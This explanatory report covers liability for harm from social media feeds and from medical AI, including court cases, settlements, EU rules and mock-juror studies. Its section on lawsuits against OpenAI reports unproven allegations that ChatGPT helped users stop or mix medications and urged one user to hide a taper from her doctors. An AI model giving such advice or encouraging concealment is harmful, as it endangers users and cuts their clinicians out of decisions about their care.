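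The plaintiff, K.G.M., testified that she had been on social media "all day long" as a child, and her case was that this heavy use had harmed her. Her lawyers argued that the companies had used endless feeds, autoplay and notifications to hook young users. Mark Zuckerberg denied that Meta had tried to increase screen time. "If you make your product better, then people will use it more," he told the court, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Meta, YouTube responsible for California teen's addiction to social media*.

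Meta blamed K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's lawyers said she had averaged one minute a day on Shorts, the site's feed of short videos, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. This was a serious weakness in the case against YouTube, since Shorts is where the site uses infinite scroll.

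In March 2026, after deliberating for nine days, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable, though not unanimously. The jurors decided that both companies had been negligent in designing and running their platforms, and had known the platforms could harm minors but had not adequately warned users. They awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. They added $3 million in punitive damages because they found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". If the compensation is split the same way as the punitive damages, Meta owes $4.2 million in total and YouTube $1.8 million.

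The verdict is not final. A judge refused to overturn it in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), but ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July and YouTube appealed a few days later.

### Proving that a feed harmed one person

K.G.M.'s lawyers had to prove that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. The negligence did not have to be the only cause, which matters because depression usually has several.

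Suppose 10 of every 100 teenagers who rarely use a feed become depressed, compared with 12 of every 100 similar teenagers who use it heavily. If the feed explains the difference, it caused about 2 of those 12 cases, but no medical test can identify which. A court that asked whether the feed more likely than not caused a particular teenager's depression would have to reject all 12 claims, because the chance is only about 17% for each. A court that asked whether the feed was a substantial factor might accept more than two, since the feed could have worsened cases it did not start. A regulator could act on the 2 extra cases per 100 without identifying the teenagers affected.

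Because of Section 230, jurors in the K.G.M. trial also had to ignore the content of the posts the plaintiff saw. But the effect of infinite scroll depends on what people are scrolling through, and an endless feed of dull videos would probably keep few children awake. Ranking is even harder to separate from content, because the company's software chooses among posts that users made.

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks social media companies have a decent defence on causation but are worried about how it will sound to a jury. He said they are settling even cases they might win, to avoid the risk of a massive verdict (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*).

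### Settlements

K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate how similar claims would fare. No other bellwether in the California litigation had reached a verdict by early November 2026. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies (Jones, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). On November 2, Snap settled with two more teenagers after jury selection began. The next bellwether trials are due to start in March 2027.

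One verdict is a poor guide to what thousands of other cases are worth. At $6 million each, the 3,137 lawsuits pending in the federal group in August would total nearly $19 billion, but the next jury might award nothing. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that bellwether cases are a statistical sample and that settling them removes the data. Settlements also don't set legal precedents, and a company that settles does not admit liability.

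State governments can avoid some of the difficulty of proving individual harm by accusing a company of misleading consumers. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about how safe its platforms were for young people, and ordered it to pay $375 million. A judge later added $567 million for teenagers' mental health and ordered Meta to protect teenage users in the state, according to Mint's *Meta Platforms ordered to pay $25 billion*. The $25 billion in that headline is the penalty in a separate New Mexico case about Meta's statements on privacy and harmful content, not the design of its feeds.

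Meta settled with nearly every state, ending a federal trial in Oakland, California, about a week after it began. The states alleged that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hid the risks, which Meta denies. WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, while Jones puts the maximum at $18 billion. Spread evenly, $17 billion would be less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. Florida's attorney general, who stayed out of the deal, called the payments "peanuts", according to Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*.

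For users, the changes to the apps matter more than the payment:

- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift.
- They can choose a feed that does not use personal data to select posts.
- Meta stops showing "like" counts on minors' posts and turns off notifications at night and during school hours by default.
- An independent auditor gets broad access to Meta's information and can speak directly to the attorneys general.

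The auditor has direct contact with the states, which is better than having the company as its only client. The daily limit falls to one hour if Meta's competitors YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules, and $5 billion of the payment depends on the states reaching similar settlements with them.

TikTok settled with Alabama on September 25, 2026, three days before trial was due to begin. The state had alleged that TikTok's endless videos were addictive and that its algorithm pushed young users towards increasingly intense content about violence and self-harm, according to Khaleej Times' *TikTok faces stricter age checks, new usage limits under Alabama settlement* (2026). TikTok denied wrongdoing. It agreed to set a two-hour daily limit and a night-time block for teenagers in Alabama, and to prompt them to take a break after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. Teenagers there can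 also choose a non-personalised feed, according to CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*.

News reports give different totals for the Alabama settlement because some leave out legal costs. TikTok will pay the state $100 million, plus $16.2 million in lawyers' fees and other costs, according to Legal Reader's *TikTok Agrees to $116 Million Alabama Settlement*. Alabama could get another $183.8 million, for a total of $300 million, if enough other states reach similar agreements. That gives Alabama a reason to encourage other states to settle instead of taking their claims to a jury.

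### The Commission's findings against TikTok and Meta

The Commission began investigating TikTok under the Digital Services Act on February 19, 2024, and has dealt with different parts of the case separately:

| Date | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding |
| December 2025 | Advertising transparency | Closed after TikTok made binding commitments |
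| February 2026 | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | Privacy of minors' accounts | Preliminary finding |
| November 6, 2026 | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding |

A rabbit hole is a feed that keeps showing someone the same type of video. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of subjects where this repetition can harm people, especially minors and vulnerable adults.

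In its November finding, the Commission accuses TikTok of two failures. The first is that it did not adequately assess how its algorithm could draw people into rabbit holes. If someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the algorithm treats this as interest and recommends more. The Commission believes repeated exposure may increase anxiety, lower self-esteem or worsen an existing eating disorder, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*.

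The second alleged failure is that TikTok's safeguards don't work well enough. Its measures to vary feeds don't do enough to reduce how often people see similar videos. Pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit choices. This is plausible, since X's published formula can produce a similar result, but TikTok has not published its weights for outsiders to check.

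The Commission wants TikTok to redesign its feed. It suggests that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. The Los Angeles Times article *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* reports that TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control".

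The preliminary finding in February concerned how much people use TikTok rather than which videos they see. The Commission alleged that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and the parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. In July 2026 the Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta on addictive design.

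A preliminary finding is an accusation, and TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing. The Commission also consults the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Children's feeds in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also requires companies to act before anyone proves an injury, but its rules for children's feeds focus on types of content. Under codes that took effect in July 2025, services whose recommender systems pose a significant risk to children should keep pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. They should also give less prominence to some other harmful content, such as violent videos. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or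 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

A filter that judges videos one at a time could allow a rabbit hole. A hundred videos about loneliness might each be harmless, but watching all of them in one night is not. The Commission's approach covers this kind of repetition, but makes it harder to say when a platform has done enough.

### Objections and remedies

One objection to holding platforms responsible for recommendations is that it will restrict lawful speech. A company that fears lawsuits over videos about eating disorders might hide all of them, including those by people describing their recovery. The changes the Commission wants from TikTok carry less of this risk because they mostly concern how the feed uses people's behaviour and do not ban any subject.

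In the United States, the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Anderson* could also help platforms. If a feed is the company's own speech, Section 230 doesn't protect it, but the First Amendment might. Courts would then have to decide whether a ranking that software generates from viewing times deserves the same protection as an editor's choice. Design rules already face legal challenges. In November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok sued California over a law banning platforms from giving users under 16 access to potentially addictive features, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*.

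Platforms can also object that the evidence of harm is uncertain. The experiments on adults found no lasting effect on average wellbeing, and almost no experiments have studied teenagers. This uncertainty is a good reason to be cautious about ordering a particular redesign, but a much weaker reason not to assess the risk, because the platforms hold the data that could settle the question. If TikTok did ignore how long minors use the app at night, it has little basis for objecting that the effects of night-time use on them are unknown.

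Enforcement is slow under both systems. The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach its preliminary finding on rabbit holes. K.G.M. sued in 2023, and the appeals were still undecided three years later. TikTok can retrain its algorithm many times in that period, so a final decision may concern a version that is no longer in use.

It is also uncertain whether the required designs would work. Removing viewing time from the score would help some users more than others. In the earlier example, a user clicked "not interested" on street-fight videos, but the next fight video still outscored a gardening video, 0.17 to 0.10, because the user was likely to keep watching the fight. Without viewing time, the fight video would score −0.43 and the gardening video about zero, so the click would have the effect the user wanted. But a teenager with an eating disorder may like every weight-loss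 video and never click "not interested". Those likes would still bring similar videos, and relying more on explicit preferences could bring even more of them.

A feed without personalisation would avoid that problem, and Facebook and Instagram users whom researchers moved to a chronological feed in 2020 spent less time on the platforms. But under the American settlements teenagers have to choose this feed themselves, and those who find the personalised feed hardest to leave may be the least likely to switch. Time limits apply by default, so they should reach more people, though a teenager who uses up two hours on Instagram can open another app. Meta has a commercial interest in making its competitors adopt the same limits, but it is probably right that the limits would work better if every platform had them.

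The regular testing that the Commission requested could answer some of these questions. TikTok could randomly assign users to a feed that does or doesn't use viewing time as a signal, then ask both groups about their sleep, mood and body image and measure how long they spend on the app. The results would be more useful if regulators could see them, since otherwise TikTok alone would decide whether the new design had worked.

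## Who is held responsible when medical AI contributes to harm

In the United States, when a clinician follows bad advice from software and a patient is harmed, the patient's clearest claim is usually against the clinician, even if the developer was better able to prevent the error. Claims against developers are harder to prove, and courts have decided few of them. A new EU directive makes such claims easier for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

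### One missed cancer and three claims

Suppose a hospital uses software that sorts chest X-rays. The software labels Maria's X-ray normal, and the radiologist, who has 80 more to read that day, agrees. Fourteen months later another doctor diagnoses lung cancer and finds a faint tumour on the old image. Maria dies, and her family considers three claims.

| Claim | What the family must prove | Where it tends to fail |
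|---|---|---|
| Malpractice, against the radiologist | A competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, and earlier treatment would probably have saved Maria | The cancer might have killed her anyway |
| Negligence, against the hospital | The hospital chose, installed or monitored the software carelessly, and this caused the miss | Few agreed standards exist for monitoring, and better monitoring might not have prevented this miss |
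| Product liability, against the developer | The software was defective, and the defect caused the harm | One missed tumour does not establish a defect, and the family lacks the developer's records |

When software labels a scan "normal" and the radiologist misses a tumour, the label does not excuse the radiologist, because the legal test is what a competent radiologist would have done. If the patient's family sued, their expert would say that the tumour was visible, and the defence would reply that it is easy to see once you know where to look.

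Causation may be harder to prove. Suppose 60 of 100 patients like Maria survive if doctors treat them promptly, and 40 survive after the delay. Of the 60 who die after a delay, 40 would have died anyway, so the chance that the delay killed Maria is one in three. A court that applied the more-likely-than-not test would reject the claim. In some states, families can instead recover damages for the lost chance of survival, though the award is usually smaller.

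The hospital may have to pay for the radiologist's negligence if it employs the radiologist, but many American radiologists work for separate practices. The family could also accuse the hospital of failing to monitor the software. Suppose monitoring would have revealed that the software had begun to miss 9 tumours in 100 instead of 5. Only four of every nine misses would be due to the decline, so the family still could not show that the decline probably caused the software to miss Maria's tumour.

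Under strict product liability, the family would not have to prove the developer was careless. But many states require the family to describe a reasonable alternative design, which is difficult for a neural network. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, lists this among the obstacles for patients, along with getting information about how the product works and proving that it caused the outcome. If the developer had advertised a sensitivity of 95%, it could also say it had told buyers to expect misses. Getting the evidence can take years, as it has in the litigation over the TruDi navigation system.

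### Contracts and FDA approval

A contract between the hospital and the developer can change who pays. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover the other's damages and legal costs. If a jury awarded Maria's family $2 million and assigned half the responsibility to the developer, a hospital that had agreed to indemnify the developer would have to pay the developer's $1 million too. The family could still sue the developer, because they never signed the contract, but the developer would have less financial reason to improve its product.

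Licence terms can also help a developer avoid liability altogether. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Any developer of clinical software could include such a term, whether or not doctors have the time or information to catch the software's mistakes.

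Premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding device review, blocks some claims under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that patients can't use state law to hold devices approved this way to safety requirements that differ from the FDA's or add to them. They can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements and state law imposes a matching duty.

Most AI devices reach the market through a different process, 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device cleared this way to proceed. Maria's family could therefore probably sue if the FDA had cleared the software, but might lose most of their claims if it had granted premarket approval. The argument for blocking claims after premarket approval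 is that a jury sees only the patient who was harmed, while the FDA also weighs the benefit to everyone else. This argument is weaker if the software's accuracy has declined since the FDA examined it.

### How mock jurors judge clinicians

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient had been harmed by a drug treatment. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Doctors who followed a recommendation for standard care were at lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care and giving standard care instead did not similarly reduce the risk.

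Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a case much like Maria's in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They randomly assigned 1,334 people to versions of a story in which a radiologist missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

| What the software did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
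| The radiologist used no software | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The software also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The software found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors were much more likely to blame a radiologist who overruled a correct alert, but agreeing with the software when it was wrong did not reduce blame by a statistically significant amount. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept doubtful alerts, which would mean more unnecessary tests for healthy patients. Telling jurors how often the software was wrong made them less likely to blame the radiologist in the brain-bleed story but made no clear difference in the cancer story.

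Both experiments used short written cases. Real jurors hear opposing experts for days and then deliberate, so the percentages are poor predictions of verdicts. The difference between the versions of each case is more informative, because only the software's role varied between them.

### Blame without control

Maria's radiologist could be what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Attention centred on the pilots' errors, although years of relying on automation had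 given them little practice for that emergency.

Maria's radiologist could disagree with the software but had not chosen it, tested it or decided how many X-rays to read that day. Automation bias also makes it harder to disagree. Some legal duties depend on clinicians knowing more about the software than they probably do. For example, the American Medical Association (AMA) opposed a federal rule that it says requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination by clinical algorithms, but a single physician sees too few patients to notice most patterns of discrimination.

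The main objection to Elish's argument is that clinicians often do have some control. A radiologist who signs a report without looking at the image deserves blame however bad the software is. Elish's concept is most useful as a reason to ask what the clinician could realistically have noticed, not as a defence for every clinician who used AI.

Philosophers have worried that nobody is responsible for some of the mistakes a learning machine makes. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it, and that nobody can fully predict what such a machine will do.

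One reply is that developers can foresee errors without knowing which patients they will affect. A developer who knows that its software misses 5% of tumours can expect it to miss about 50 in every 1,000, and can be responsible for selling it anyway or for failing to warn hospitals. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to handle such cases. We can ask a developer to explain or repair a harm without first establishing that the developer deserves punishment.

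Compensation might not satisfy Maria's family. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish a gap in culpability from gaps in people's ability to explain what happened and in their willingness to prevent it happening again. An insurer could pay the family in full without anyone finding out why the software missed the tumour.

### Who should pay

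An AMA issue brief published in October 2026 gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The brief also criticises the indemnity clauses that vendors put in contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports the AMA's general principle that accountability should rest with those best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

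In Maria's case, that might be the developer if the software was weak at finding faint tumours, the hospital if it had connected the software to the wrong scanner, or the radiologist if the tumour was obvious. The principle is sensible because it places liability on someone who can reduce the risk, but it would be hard to apply when all three could have prevented the same miss.

In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance, and it wants hospitals, insurers or vendors to be responsible for harm from products they require physicians to use. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the policy would also protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or reject its advice.

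Protecting physicians who reject AI advice would address the problem Bernstein and colleagues found, since radiologists would have less to fear from overruling a doubtful alert. Protecting physicians who accept the advice is riskier, because they would have less reason to check it. It would also leave Maria's family with only the two harder claims, unless lawmakers made those easier to prove. The AMA's proposals would move costs away from physicians, which is unsurprising because the AMA represents them.

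The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, placed liability on the physician alone, according to the AMA's account in Law360. The advantage is that patients know whom to sue. Cohen told Law360 that he was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and thought hospitals should bear some liability if they bought or introduced AI poorly.

Hospitals are also trying to limit their liability. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, told Tanner that hospitals and the leading AI companies were in a "standoff" over who would control AI agents and be responsible for them. He said providers are liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Hospitals worry particularly about agents that act without a clinician's approval or expose patients' records. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want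 developers to monitor performance, because hospitals often can't see how the products work.

Developers say that the clinician makes the decision and the hospital controls how staff use the product. They also have a reasonable argument against paying for every error. Suppose radiologists alone miss 100 of 1,000 cancers, and radiologists with the software miss 50. A developer that had to compensate all 50 patients could go out of business even though its product halved the number of missed cancers.

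Strict liability would spare patients from proving carelessness, but it would not require payment for all 50 misses if patients still had to prove a defect. Compulsory insurance would ensure that a small developer could pay, and an insurer might charge more for a product with a poor record. But insurers generally pay only after someone has established that the insured company is liable.

A compensation fund could avoid that problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (Maliha, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) discusses no-fault systems like the US programme for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax on each dose. If one scan in 20,000 led to a payment, and payments averaged $400,000, a fee of $20 per scan would cover them. The fund would still have to decide which cancers were treatable when the software missed them. A flat fee would also give developers no reason to improve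 their products, so the fee should depend on each product's record.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Sometimes the disputed decision is whether to pay for care. In the Minnesota lawsuit over nH Predict, the plaintiffs allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used the algorithm in place of doctors.

Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The algorithm compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care they will need. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's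 estimates. If managers did set that goal, the estimate worked much like a limit, even if a person signed each decision.

UnitedHealth denies using the tool to decide coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services company, said the tool serves "as a guide" to the care a patient may need (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. Many news reports say that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, but that figure covers only the denials that patients appealed. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be much lower than 90%, though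 it could also be far above the 0.18% reversed on appeal.

The plaintiffs may not need to know the algorithm's error rate. Federal law blocked several of their state claims, but the judge let them sue for breach of contract because UnitedHealth's policy documents said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. They can therefore win by proving that UnitedHealth broke this promise, without proving that the algorithm was defective.

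The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose documents about how the nH Predict algorithm works and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over its internal AI board's reviews of the algorithm, but not the source code or underlying data. The judge cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the algorithm.

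Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask to represent all affected patients, and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Cigna, another insurer, faces a similar lawsuit in California, where patients want to represent 3 million members (Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

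### Health advice from ChatGPT

Several people sued OpenAI in 2026 over health advice from ChatGPT. Their allegations remain unproven. All four lawsuits described here concern conversations from when GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since retired, was in use.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a plan to cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, a seizure medicine, from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days, and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. According to the complaint, the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said newer models are better at recognising urgent situations (Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT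 Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*, 2026).

Scott Winters, a former pastor, is suing OpenAI for negligence and strict product liability, among other claims (Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*). He alleges that ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner when he had dizzy spells, and that weeks of immobility led to a nearly fatal blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT should never replace medical care (*ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). The company's terms of service say that people use ChatGPT's answers at their "sole risk".

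The family of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, alleges that ChatGPT suggested he take Xanax while he was using kratom, a herbal drug (Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*). David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT's advice on psychiatric medicines contributed to his stay in a mental health facility. He admits in his complaint that ChatGPT sometimes told him to follow his doctor's orders, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. OpenAI could use that to argue he chose which advice to follow.

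These plaintiffs have the conversations as evidence, but to use product liability law they must show that a chatbot is a product. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the group of cases now before a San Francisco court, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In a Florida case about a mass shooting, it argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026).

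The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about another chatbot. National Law Review says the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence's point of view, says the court left the question open. The case settled before the court reached the merits, and a Florida ruling does not bind a California judge.

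OpenAI's published rules for its models firmly forbid reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. Wan's parents argue that a safer design was possible because OpenAI could have forbidden prescription advice just as firmly. The copyright rule is good evidence that OpenAI could have written such a rule, but not that the model would always have followed it. A total ban could also prevent a chatbot from warning someone that suddenly stopping a seizure medicine is dangerous.

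Nelson's family and Rosenthal also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. If courts accepted that, they might judge ChatGPT's advice against a competent doctor's, which is a clearer standard than whether a language model was reasonably designed. But licensing laws exist to control who may act as a doctor, and a broad ruling could make it risky to offer any software that answers ordinary health questions.

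### Insured prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions in Utah, treats its service as part of medical practice and has bought malpractice insurance. Anderson sees this purchase as a sign that more technology companies may accept shared liability. He told Tanner that Utah was considering a system of shared liability.

Utah allowed a chatbot to renew prescriptions under a 12-month agreement (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), through a programme that can waive laws for AI companies. The chatbot confirms that a patient has a valid prescription, asks about their medical history, and then renews the prescription or refers the patient to a human. Agreements under this programme can include payments to harmed users and civil fines (JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*).

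When KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* appeared in July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal by Doctronic's chatbot, so a patient harmed then might have had an ordinary malpractice claim against the reviewing doctor. Doctronic expected to stop these reviews soon. A patient harmed after that would probably have to sue the company, and a court would have to decide whether to compare the chatbot with a competent doctor or with other software.

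Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce answered them in April in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). KSL reports that the board's head learned about the programme from the news, and that Doctronic would not say whether it had sought the FDA's permission. Insurance gives a harmed patient a source of compensation, but it is a poor substitute for an independent review before launch.

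### European law

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines software as a product, while American courts are still debating whether it is one. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and older rules apply to earlier ones. Patients have to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. A developer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to them.

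The directive also makes proof easier. If Maria's family presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court could order the developer to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. The court would have to presume that the software was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer failed to disclose the evidence.
- The software broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that type of harm.
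- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

If technical complexity made it excessively difficult for the family to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court could also presume whichever of these the family showed to be likely. The developer could try to disprove any of these presumptions. It might still win if its software met a reasonable standard and Maria's tumour was one of the expected misses. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict that defence.

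The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, design for human oversight and monitor performance after sale. Hospitals that use these systems must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee them, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and stop using a system and report it if they find a serious risk.

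Lawmakers postponed these duties in July 2026. They will apply from August 2, 2028, to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, a year later than planned. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage and setting health insurance prices, they will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. Until the duties apply, a family could not rely on a breach of them for a presumption of defect, but could rely on a breach of the medical device safety requirements, which already apply.

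Claims over a radiologist's mistake or a hospital's careless monitoring fall outside the directive and remain under each country's negligence law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made some of these claims easier to prove.
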